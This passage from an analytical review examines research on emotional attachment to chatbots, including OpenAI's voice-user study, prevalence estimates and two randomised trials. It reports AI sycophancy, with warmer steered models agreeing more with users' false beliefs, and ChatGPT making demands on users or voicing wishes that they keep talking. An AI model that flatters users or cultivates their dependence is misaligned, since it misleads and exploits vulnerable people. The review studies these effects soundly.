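The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations. That is about 12 per conversation rather than 25, which is consistent with the program often skipping the second tier. Some accounts of the study give a much larger figure. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* refers to "over 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The mistake seems to come from OpenAI and MIT's joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which has "nearly 40 million". Both figures appear to count classifications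 as interactions, and readers who take them for conversations will think the study was more than ten times as large as it was.

Every classifier returned "yes" more often for power users than for the control group. The rate was more than twice as high for three classifiers of ChatGPT's messages: using pet names, making demands on the user, and expressing a wish of its own, such as wanting the user to keep talking. Heavy users may prompt this behaviour, or people may talk more to a chatbot that behaves this way, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Power users who had given ChatGPT standing instructions on how to respond showed much the same range of emotional cues as those who hadn't.

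To see how emotional use varied between individuals, the researchers narrowed the power users to about 6,000 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained the cue and ranked people by that share. For most classifiers, most people showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth, or about 600 people, and for a few of them it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Because each classifier had its own ranking, the 600 people who most often sought comfort were not necessarily the 600 whom ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

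Heavy use and emotional use are therefore different, even among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users. If a chatbot mainly harms people who use it both heavily and emotionally, a trial of a thousand ordinary adults may include only a few of them, and their decline would barely change the average.

### Three months of conversations

Emotional use might also grow over time, as people get used to confiding in ChatGPT. To check, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained a given cue on each day, and fitted a straight line to these daily shares. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of people had rising ones, meaning that the cue appeared in a growing share of their conversations.

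This is some evidence against a general shift toward emotional use, but it has limits. People entered the group on an unusually busy day, so the researchers would have missed any earlier rise in their emotional use. They also drew trend lines only for people who were active on at least 14 days, roughly half of the power users. The lines track the share of conversations that were emotional, so someone who doubled both their emotional and practical conversations would have a flat line.

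The rising group is also uncertain, because on a day with only one conversation the share is either 0% or 100%. The daily figures therefore jump around, and some lines will rise by chance. Where the rise is real, its cause is unknown. Phang and colleagues point out that they knew too little about these people to distinguish the effects of ChatGPT's behaviour from the effects of events in their lives.

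Nobody gave these users a wellbeing questionnaire. Emotional cues show what people use ChatGPT for, but they can't show how those people's lives are going. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening about a husband who has died will set off several classifiers whether the conversations help her, harm her or do neither.

The study also excluded people who reported being under 18. OpenAI has since released figures on teenagers, who average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures don't show how attached the heaviest teenage users are.

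### Calling ChatGPT a friend

In mid-November 2024 the researchers invited both groups to answer 11 questions in a pop-up. Of the 4,076 responses, 2,333 came from the control group and 1,743 from power users. For ten of the questions, people chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from −2 to 2.

The groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to say that ChatGPT had helped them cope with difficult emotional situations, that they considered it a friend, and that they were more comfortable talking to it than to people face to face. Only a minority of each group considered it a friend or were more comfortable talking to it than to people.

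Power users also expected to be slightly more upset than the control group if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed, but they agreed slightly less that they enjoyed casual conversations with it. This is weak evidence that people can keep wanting something after they come to like it less. The differences are small and are between groups rather than within individuals, and people who enjoy casual conversation less may use ChatGPT for other things.

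The survey also has a sampling problem. Respondents volunteered, and the pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People who used ChatGPT only on a phone never saw the questions, and they may include many of the heaviest voice users.

The researchers compared survey answers with behaviour for about 400 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in their conversations. They also expressed more affection, attributed more human qualities to ChatGPT and sought its support more often.

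This suggests the classifiers pick up something that users recognise in themselves. But part of the agreement is built in, because the instructions for the affection classifier give "You're a great friend" as an example of what to look for. People who call ChatGPT a friend in conversation will tend to score higher for that reason alone. The size of the link is also uncertain, with only 400 people spread over five possible answers.

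### From 0.15% to more than a million people

The study of voice users can't show how common emotional dependence is among ChatGPT users, because it deliberately selected the heaviest ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of all users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment.

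OpenAI produces such figures by writing a detailed guide to what healthy and worrying conversations look like, asking outside mental health experts to review the definitions, and then using an automated system to estimate how often real conversations fit them. For what it calls emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This test combines emotional dependence with problematic use and is much stricter than the cues in the voice study. Thanking ChatGPT for being there would count as affection in that study but would not by itself suggest emotional reliance.

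A share of 0.15% is about one person in 670. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number at 1.2 million people. OpenAI has since announced 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At the same rate, that would now be 1.8 million people, but the share may well have changed because both the models and their users are different.

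Even the original estimate of 1.2 million is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI explains that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful proportion of rare cases. When cases are this rare, a tiny error rate makes a large difference to the total. Suppose 800,000 people are truly attached and the system catches 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 560,000 people. The total would be 1.2 million, but nearly half would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 160,000 people who are attached. These error rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish the real ones alongside its estimate.

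The estimate also covers a single week. The number over a year will be about the same if the same people show signs of attachment every week, but much larger if different people do.

Alongside that estimate, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added all three figures and got nearly three million people. That total is too high because, as OpenAI notes, some users appear in more than one category.

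Personal conversations are far more common than signs of attachment. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek advice about life, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). Because this is a share of conversations, we can't tell from it how many people seek such advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a sister isn't necessarily attached to it.

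OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests of how ChatGPT responds to people who seem attached to it, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% with the August 2025 version of its default model to 98% with the October version. The company built these tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. Better replies might make fewer people dependent, but the tests measure only the replies, and showing a drop in dependence would require a new count of users.

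Platformer's columnist hoped that OpenAI would publish a new count six months or a year later. Outsiders can't produce one, and Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the gap in public knowledge on the companies' deliberate secrecy. OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, so a fall from 0.15% could reflect a narrower definition rather than fewer attached people.

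## The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang and colleagues ran a trial at the MIT Media Lab, in collaboration with OpenAI, in which participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires. It was much smaller than OpenAI's study of voice users, which covered millions of conversations but had no such questionnaires. The trial's reported results changed between two versions of the paper, but both versions report that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month than people who spent less. The heavier users also socialised less, were more dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use.

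The March 2025 version also reported effects of voice compared with text and of some topics compared with others. A later revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of any assigned chatbot or topic. The remaining result concerns something participants chose themselves, so it does not come from a randomised comparison.

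### What participants did for 28 days

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The personal group got daily prompts, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group got prompts such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the open-ended group got no prompts. Each of the nine resulting conditions had about 109 of the 981 people who finished.

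With a daily minimum of five minutes, they held 31,857 conversations, or about 32 each, with roughly ten messages per conversation.

The conditions did change how people and ChatGPT talked. According to OpenAI and MIT's joint announcement, personal conversations contained more emotional expression from both users and ChatGPT than non-personal ones, and typed conversations had more emotional cues per message than spoken ones. The trial therefore can't have detected no difference in outcomes simply because all nine groups had the same conversations.

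Across all participants, average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialisation. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT kept people company while they saw less of their friends, because everyone in it had a chatbot. Both averages might have fallen anyway. Loneliness also fell in the control group of De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial, and social contact rises and falls with holidays and the weather. The people who became less lonely also may not be the ones who socialised less.

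### How much worse the heavier users were

The regression coefficients for all four outcomes, including the 0.034 for loneliness, are differences per standard deviation of daily use, not per extra minute. Fang and colleagues don't report that standard deviation in minutes, but the margins of error in an appendix imply it was about 2.7 minutes a day.

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.7, a difference of about 22 minutes, or roughly 8.3 standard deviations. Multiplying each coefficient by 8.3 gives the predicted difference between these two participants.

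| Outcome | Scale | Difference for 2.7 more minutes a day | Difference between average and heaviest user | Equivalent on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | +0.3 | Two of eight answers one step higher |
| Socialisation | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.4 | Two or three of six answers one step lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | +0.8 | Four of five answers one step higher |
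| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.3 | Three or four of eleven answers one step higher |

Dependence shows the largest difference. Starting from the average score of 1.45 after the first week, the heaviest user would score about 2.3. This is well above average but still below the midpoint of 3, so this person would on balance disagree that they were dependent. Misreading the coefficient as a per-minute figure would give a score of 3.7 and wrongly suggest that the person would on balance agree.

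Hardly anyone used ChatGPT nearly as much as the heaviest user, though. A more typical heavy user, who spent about eight minutes a day on it, differed from the average user only by the small amounts in the table's third column.

The comparison also assumes that the relationship between use and outcomes is a straight line from 5 minutes to 28, with few participants near 28 minutes to test that assumption. Those few strongly affect the line's slope, so a handful of unusual people could skew it. If the standard deviation was 2.7 minutes, the heaviest user alone accounts for about 7% of the variation in use among the 981 participants.

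Phang and colleagues avoided this assumption by dividing the participants into tenths and comparing them. The top tenth, about 98 people, stood out for being more dependent and socialising less. The researchers don't mention loneliness in their summary of this result, so the evidence that the heaviest users were lonelier comes mainly from the regression. They also found that people who were lonely at the start tended to do worse. We can't infer much about ChatGPT from this, because most people who are lonely at the start of a month are still lonely at the end of it, whatever they do in between.

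The March version also has a puzzling regression table, which lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting a model, so a regression like this one should have slightly fewer of them than people. Counting each person five times, for a total of 4,905, and subtracting nine for the quantities a model like this one estimates would give 4,896.

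If that happened, the coefficients could still be about right, but the margins of error would be too narrow by a factor of up to 2.2, so chance results would look statistically significant too often.

The link between use and loneliness would probably remain significant after a correction. If people's loneliness scores at the start and end of the month have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a questionnaire like this, counting each of the 981 people once would give the loneliness coefficient a standard error of about 0.015. The coefficient is 0.034, a little over twice its standard error, so it would still be significant, but only narrowly. The coefficient for dependence is three times as large and is probably more likely to remain significant. In the revision, Fang and colleagues still describe consistently worse outcomes among people who used the chatbot more.

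### The voice and topic results

In March, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, while non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

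OpenAI and MIT gave much the same account in their joint announcement, adding that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Of all these statements, only the last fits the revision well.

In the March version, Fang and colleagues found no effects of chatbot or topic when they compared the groups as assigned. The apparent benefit of voice depended on adjusting for usage time, which was already a reason to doubt it. Phang and colleagues likewise report that voice went with better emotional wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration".

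Controlling for usage undermines the random assignment here, because people decided how much to use the chatbot after they found out which one they had. Those with the text chatbot averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Someone who types for 5.3 minutes a day is therefore keener than most of the text group, while someone who speaks for 5.3 minutes is less keen than most of the engaging-voice group. If keen users tend to be more dependent for any reason, text will look worse than voice at the same number of minutes, even if the voice has no effect on anyone.

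The number of comparisons was also a problem. Each outcome had four tests, two comparing a voice with text and two comparing a kind of topic with open-ended conversation, which makes 16 tests for the four outcomes. Testing whether each difference changes with use brings the total to 32. At the usual threshold, one or two of these would be significant by chance. If the researchers had also counted every person five times in these tests, chance could have produced about 12 significant results. The claims about heavy users of a particular chatbot or topic rested on few people, since the top tenth of users averages only about 11 people per condition.

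Despite the revised result, speaking and typing could still have slightly different effects. Each version of ChatGPT had about 327 users, enough to detect a difference between two versions of roughly 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations, depending on how stable the scores are. Large differences are therefore unlikely after a month of five-minute conversations.

This result doesn't show that extra minutes are harmless. The engaging voice led people to talk for 1.8 minutes a day longer than text did, and they didn't end up detectably lonelier. But even if extra use causes loneliness at the full rate that the regression suggests, 1.8 minutes would add only about 0.02 points, which is about a quarter of the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect.

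### Trust, friendship and satisfaction

Fang and colleagues found no significant relationship between any of the four outcomes and participants' satisfaction with ChatGPT or their ratings of conversation quality. The trial therefore gives no support to the idea that enjoying a chatbot is itself a warning sign, or to using satisfaction as a stand-in for wellbeing.

This result would be more convincing if fewer people had dropped out of the trial. Those who found ChatGPT tedious had good reason to stop, and if almost everyone who stayed was fairly satisfied, their satisfaction varied little, which would make it hard to detect a relationship with anything else.

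In the revision, Fang and colleagues report that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more "social attraction" towards it, meaning they saw it as a possible friend, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. In the joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT describe these participants as people who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal lives. They also report a similar pattern among people who tend to become strongly attached in their relationships. In the March version, that tendency was associated with greater loneliness.

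Satisfaction with ChatGPT and seeing it as a friend probably differ because only the second is a judgement about a relationship. Someone can be delighted with ChatGPT, as with a good dictionary, and not miss it on holiday.

This does not show that liking a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Someone with nobody to call at night might start relying on ChatGPT first, and come to think of it as a friend as a result. Or some people may trust easily and attach quickly, and would give high answers to both sets of questions about almost any regular companion.

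Some of the link may also come from overlap in the questionnaires, because a person who says the chatbot could be their friend and that they feel dependent on it may be reporting the same feeling twice.

A better test is to randomly assign people to more or less likeable chatbots and see whether their dependence differs. The engaging voice was a mild version of this test, and it had no detectable effect on dependence. This is only weak evidence against the idea that likeability affects dependence, because a more expressive voice is very different from a chatbot that behaves like a friend. Kirk and colleagues' trial tests the idea more directly by varying how relationship-seeking the model was.

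### Other explanations for the link with heavy use

Participants chose how long to talk, so other differences between them could explain the link with heavy use. Dependence could also cause heavy use, since someone who misses ChatGPT will open it more often, and this would produce the same coefficient as heavy use causing dependence.

Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, though measuring it before the trial might have helped. If people become attached in the first few days, the analysis treats that attachment as part of their starting point, and the coefficient of 0.10 doesn't include it. But someone who had relied on ChatGPT for a year before enrolling would look the same at that point as someone who became attached in six days.

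Average daily use covers the whole month, so it combines use from before and after the first dependence score. A more informative analysis would compare people who were equally dependent at the end of one week and test whether those who used ChatGPT more during the next week then became more dependent. A bad week at work could still cause both the heavier use and the greater dependence, but the analysis would at least measure use before the later dependence score.

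The loss of 61% of the people recruited could also create a false link between heavy use and poor wellbeing. For example, a trial might recruit 100 heavy users and 100 light users, and half of each group might have a bad month, so heavy use is unrelated to how the month goes. Everyone having a good month finishes the trial, but people having a bad month stay only if they find the chatbot comforting. All 50 of the heavy users having a bad month stay, but only 10 of the 50 light users do. Among those who finish, 50 of 100 heavy users had a bad month, compared with 10 of 60 light users, even though heavy use harmed no one.

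These numbers are invented, and dropout could just as well have hidden real harm, for example if the heavy users who were struggling most left the trial. But both possibilities are plausible, because more people left than finished.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours a day. Extending the regression line to three hours a day would predict a dependence score of nearly 8, on a scale that stops at 5. The relationship must flatten at some point, but the trial data don't show where, or whether it gets steeper first.

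In their joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT acknowledge many of these limits. They say the design can't establish whether longer use or people's personal characteristics caused the worse outcomes, and they advise against generalising from the results. They add that people may not report their feelings accurately, that real changes in wellbeing may take longer than four weeks to appear, and that they studied only English conversations with participants in the United States. People who use other chatbots might fare differently.

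The researchers also warn that effects on the small group who use ChatGPT emotionally could go unnoticed in an average. If 2% of participants became much lonelier, say by a full point on the loneliness scale, the average would rise by only 0.02.

The revised abstract is more careful than the March one. Fang and colleagues report the lack of effects from the assigned conditions first, and describe the heavier users as people who "voluntarily" used the chatbot more. The new title is less careful because it refers to the "effects of extended chatbot use", although the researchers never assigned anyone to extended use and their finding about it is a correlation.

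The French trial by Fréget, Reshef and Senik provides better evidence that chatbot use can cause loneliness, because they assigned daily personal conversations at random. In the ChatGPT trial, people who got personal prompts did not end up detectably lonelier than those who discussed other things. These results could both be right, since everyone in the ChatGPT trial talked to a chatbot every day. If the daily habit matters more than the topic, it would have affected all the groups alike.

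## When enjoyment fades but attachment grows

Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether seeing ChatGPT as a friend makes people dependent on it, because their participants formed that view on their own. Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the chatbot was by randomly assigning 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model that ranged from warm and personal to cold and formal. They measured each person's enjoyment, attachment and wellbeing over four weeks.

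People found the warm versions more engaging at first, but most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the month. They still grew sadder about parting from the warm versions, and their emotional and social health ended up no better than that of people with a cold version. The researchers see this as an early sign of a pattern seen in addiction, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

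### How liking and wanting come apart

The idea that enjoyment and desire can separate comes mainly from research on drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they arrived at it in the 1980s, when most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. In one experiment, contrary to that view, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's reward areas still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. They never ate or drank voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do.

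Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, likewise rate milkshakes normally even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Wanting can also occur without liking. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel, or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often, even though they insisted that both were worthless.

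Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction develops because repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more reactive in some vulnerable people, without making the drug more pleasant. Reminders of the drug then set off bursts of desire, sometimes years after the person has stopped taking it. According to the older opponent-process theory, each dose brings pleasure followed by an unpleasant after-effect, which grows with repetition until people take the drug mainly to escape it. Robinson and Berridge object that many people relapse long after withdrawal has passed.

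Some evidence suggests that ordinary habits can follow the same pattern. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, surveyed 749 people about four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, including social media use, gaming and shopping. Participants imagined being about to start each one they felt they had overdone, then rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People who did something more often or more intensely expected to need more willpower to resist it, but not to enjoy it more.

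This was a one-time survey, so it can't show that wanting grew as the habit did. Self-reports may also be a poor way to separate wanting from liking because, as File and colleagues acknowledge, people who stop wanting something may conclude that they no longer like it. The chatbot trial also relied on self-reports, but its repeated ratings at least show how each answer changed.

### Five settings of one chatbot

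Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly a model was by altering its internal workings with a steering vector. If they had used written instructions, participants could have told the model to stop being friendly. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's replies in a particular direction.

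The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta had made available for anyone to modify. The researchers multiplied their vector by a number called λ (lambda) and added the result at layer 31. At λ = +1 they added the full vector, at λ = +0.5 they added half of it, and at λ = 0 they left the model unchanged. At λ = −0.5 and λ = −1 they subtracted half the vector and the full vector.

To find the vector, they first had three language models write thousands of examples, each with a message from a user, a warm reply and a cold one. In the warm replies, the AI might joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own or take a personal interest in the user. The researchers then looked for the vector *v* that minimises

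$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(W \mid A + dv)}{\pi(W \mid A)} \;-\; d\beta \log \frac{\pi(C \mid A + dv)}{\pi(C \mid A)}\right)\right]$$

Here *A* is the model's activations for the user's message, *W* is the warm reply, *C* is the cold reply, and π is the probability of a reply. Each fraction compares a reply's probability with and without the vector. The number *d* switches at random between +1, which adds the vector, and −1, which subtracts it. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is an average over the examples.

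Suppose adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one. The expression in the large brackets is then positive, which the training rewards. If subtracting the vector does the reverse, the minus sign in *d* makes the expression positive again. The training thus produces a single vector that works in both directions.

Steering kept the chatbot's warmth more stable than written instructions did. When simulated users asked for less friendliness, warmth fell by about four points on a ten-point scale in a chatbot that relied on written instructions, but by less than a quarter of a point in the steered model. The unsteered model changed as easily as the ones with written instructions, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison and compared the two warm versions (λ = +0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). In a separate study of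 297 people, participants rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering strength, λ, increased, and its replies stayed almost as coherent.

As the model became warmer, it also became more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of settings, from −1.5 to +1.5. Other researchers found the same link when they retrained five other models to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). Participants in the trial may therefore have been responding partly to agreement rather than friendliness.

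The trial also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to discuss UK policy. Separately, it gave the model access to earlier conversations for a random half of the participants. In all, there were 20 combinations of conditions with about 100 people in each, but the comparison of warm with cold pools these groups, leaving about 800 people on each side. A further 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

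### A smaller advantage by the twentieth conversation

The table shows how far the warm versions' average ratings exceeded those of the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 | Stayed near zero |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Grew |
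| Feeling that the AI understands | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones from the start, but this advantage shrank by 62% between the first and the twentieth conversation. More than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points per conversation. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, a loss of only about 3 points out of 100 over the month.

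Boredom with the daily task can't explain this, because people with the cold versions did the same task and enjoyed it more as time went on. The novelty of the warm style may have worn off, and people with the cold versions may have got used to doing without it. Either way, people were judging style rather than usefulness, since they rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout.

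Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. At the first session, people who discussed their feelings found the AI 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did, but there was no clear difference when averaged over the month. Those who discussed their feelings also found the AI 4.3 points less helpful on average. People may have less to say about their feelings on the twentieth day than about a new policy question.

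Access to earlier conversations made no detectable difference to any of these ratings, although people did notice it. Of those whose model had this access, 83.6% thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the others. People also thought the warm versions were more personalised than the cold ones, even when the model had no access to earlier conversations. A friendly manner may give people much of what they would get from a chatbot with that access.

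Ratings of single conversations could mislead companies that train chatbots on them. A developer who looked only at first conversations would see an advantage of 11 points, nearly three times what remained after 20. The trial doesn't show how quickly the advantage would shrink with a better chatbot. It used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, and a more interesting chatbot might hold people's attention for longer.

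### Sadness at parting

The researchers treat the weekly rating of sadness as their main measure of attachment and "wanting", and it averaged 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. This is better evidence than the correlations in the ChatGPT trial because the researchers assigned the warm versions at random. People with a warm version also placed their AI 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. This was one of the largest effects in the trial, though the average participant still saw the AI as a tool.

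The growth in sadness is less clearly tied to warmth. Sadness about parting from the chatbot rose by 1.92 points a week across all the versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. The fitted trends imply that the difference between warm and cold versions widened from about 5 points in the first week to about 7 in the last. Most of the effect of warmth therefore appeared within a week, and sadness also grew among people using the cold versions, which made no attempt to befriend them.

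The final week accounts for much of the rise. In earlier weeks, participants who finished on Friday knew they could talk to the AI again on Monday, but in the fourth week the conversations were ending for good. People may have been no more attached by then, only more aware that they were about to lose the conversations. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen group after two weeks that their conversations were ending. If that group were as sad as people who leave after four weeks, the extra two weeks would have added little.

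The participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues consider this more worrying than the loss of novelty, and it is their best argument that the relationship was not simply maturing. Long marriages and friendships often lose their novelty as they deepen, so rising sadness and fading excitement don't have to be a bad sign, but people in such relationships usually come to feel better understood.

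Emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether people had acted on its advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of this gap comes from the questions themselves, because someone who spends ten minutes discussing housing policy gets little advice to act on.

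### The goodbye test and the wish for more

At the end of the month, 44% of participants stayed without extra pay to say goodbye to the AI. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the weekly question measured real attachment.

Among people who had only one conversation, 28% chose to say goodbye, so much of this behaviour may be politeness or curiosity. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations, but people who signed up for a month may already have been keener on AI.

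Warmth had a less consistent effect on goodbyes than on ratings. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but the coldest version also got many, and overall the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people wanted to see how a very formal machine would handle a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The test therefore supports the idea that people grow attached to a chatbot they talk to every day, but only weakly supports the idea that warmth is the reason.

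The effect on people's plans for the future was clearer. After a month with a warm version of the AI, participants rated their likelihood of seeking companionship or emotional support from AI 5.83 points higher than after a month with a cold one. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.4 points compared with political ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect on these plans a month later. These ratings measure intentions, which people may not act on.

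People who were already heavy users of AI wanted future AI companionship 19.9 points more than those who had rarely or never used it, and were 11.4 points sadder when conversations ended. Participants with poorer social health, meaning they were lonelier and had less contact with others, found the AI slightly less engaging than other participants did but wanted more AI companionship in future. This gap between liking and wanting is a difference between people rather than a change over time, and it may only mean that someone with few friends is more willing to settle for company they don't much enjoy.

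The trial found no good evidence that warm chatbots affect such people most. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly to a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics, and no result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Heavy AI users seem to become more attached to whatever chatbot they are given. But tests of this kind need very large samples, so the trial could have missed smaller differences.

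### Why moderate warmth had the largest effects

Engagingness, likeability, sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship were all highest with the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) and lower with the warmest (λ = 1). The average for the warm versions combines these two settings, so it understates the moderate version's effect on these measures.

Kirk and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the ratings at the five settings of λ. Ratings rise with λ, but the squared term lowers them at both extremes, and the cubed term lowers them further at the warm end. With only five settings, the peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

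The researchers' explanation is a version of the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone may enjoy a chatbot that jokes and asks about their mother, but recoil when it describes its own childhood. This is plausible, though the trial did not test it. Warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so people may have begun to find their praise insincere. Incoherent replies are a less likely cause, because in the earlier study of 297 people, the warmest version was almost as coherent as the others.

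People may also have disagreed about the warmest version. If some loved it and others couldn't stand it, its average score would be mediocre, and a milder version that annoyed nobody would score higher. The version with the best average could then be wrong for many individuals.

Commercial chatbots may be close to the relationship-seeking setting with the largest effects. The researchers had a language model rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about λ = 0.28. Later models may have reached or passed the setting with the largest effects if the trend has continued, but companies also adjust their models' personalities in response to complaints.

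### A month later, no gain in wellbeing

People felt 2.9 points more positive right after talking to the warm versions than to the cold ones, allowing for how they had felt beforehand, but this difference shrank over the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). In an earlier version of the paper, the margin of error for emotional health ran from 0.10 standard deviations worse to 0.06 better, so an average effect large enough for people to notice is unlikely, at least from five to ten minutes of use a day.

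The choice of topic may have mattered slightly. At the end of the month, people who had discussed their feelings scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who had discussed politics. A difference of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. The difference was 0.09 in the earlier version of the paper, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

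Because the topics were randomly assigned, the comparison is fair, but it can't show whether emotional conversations did harm. The difference would be 0.06 if talking about politics raised emotional health by 0.06 and talking about feelings had no effect. It would also be 0.06 if talking about politics had no effect and talking about feelings lowered emotional health by 0.06. Only in the second case would the emotional conversations have hurt people.

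To choose between these explanations, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one conversation. The emotional group's health was about the same as theirs, while the political group's was better. The researchers conclude that people may have spent time on emotional conversations that could have done them more good elsewhere.

The estimate behind this conclusion doesn't match its margin of error. The newest version of the paper puts the political group's advantage over the single-conversation group at 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate of this kind should lie in the middle of its margin, which here would be about 0.165. The earlier version gave 0.16 with the same margin, so the researchers seem to have updated the estimate but not the margin. If the correct margin is as wide as the old one, it runs from just above zero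 to about 0.18, and the benefit of political conversations would be much less certain than reported.

Even if the margin is correct, this comparison doesn't show cause and effect, because participants were not randomly assigned to the studies. Someone with time for a conversation every weekday may have a steadier month ahead than someone who signs up for one session. The researchers adjusted for participants' emotional health at the start, but that adjustment doesn't account for how their lives were about to change.

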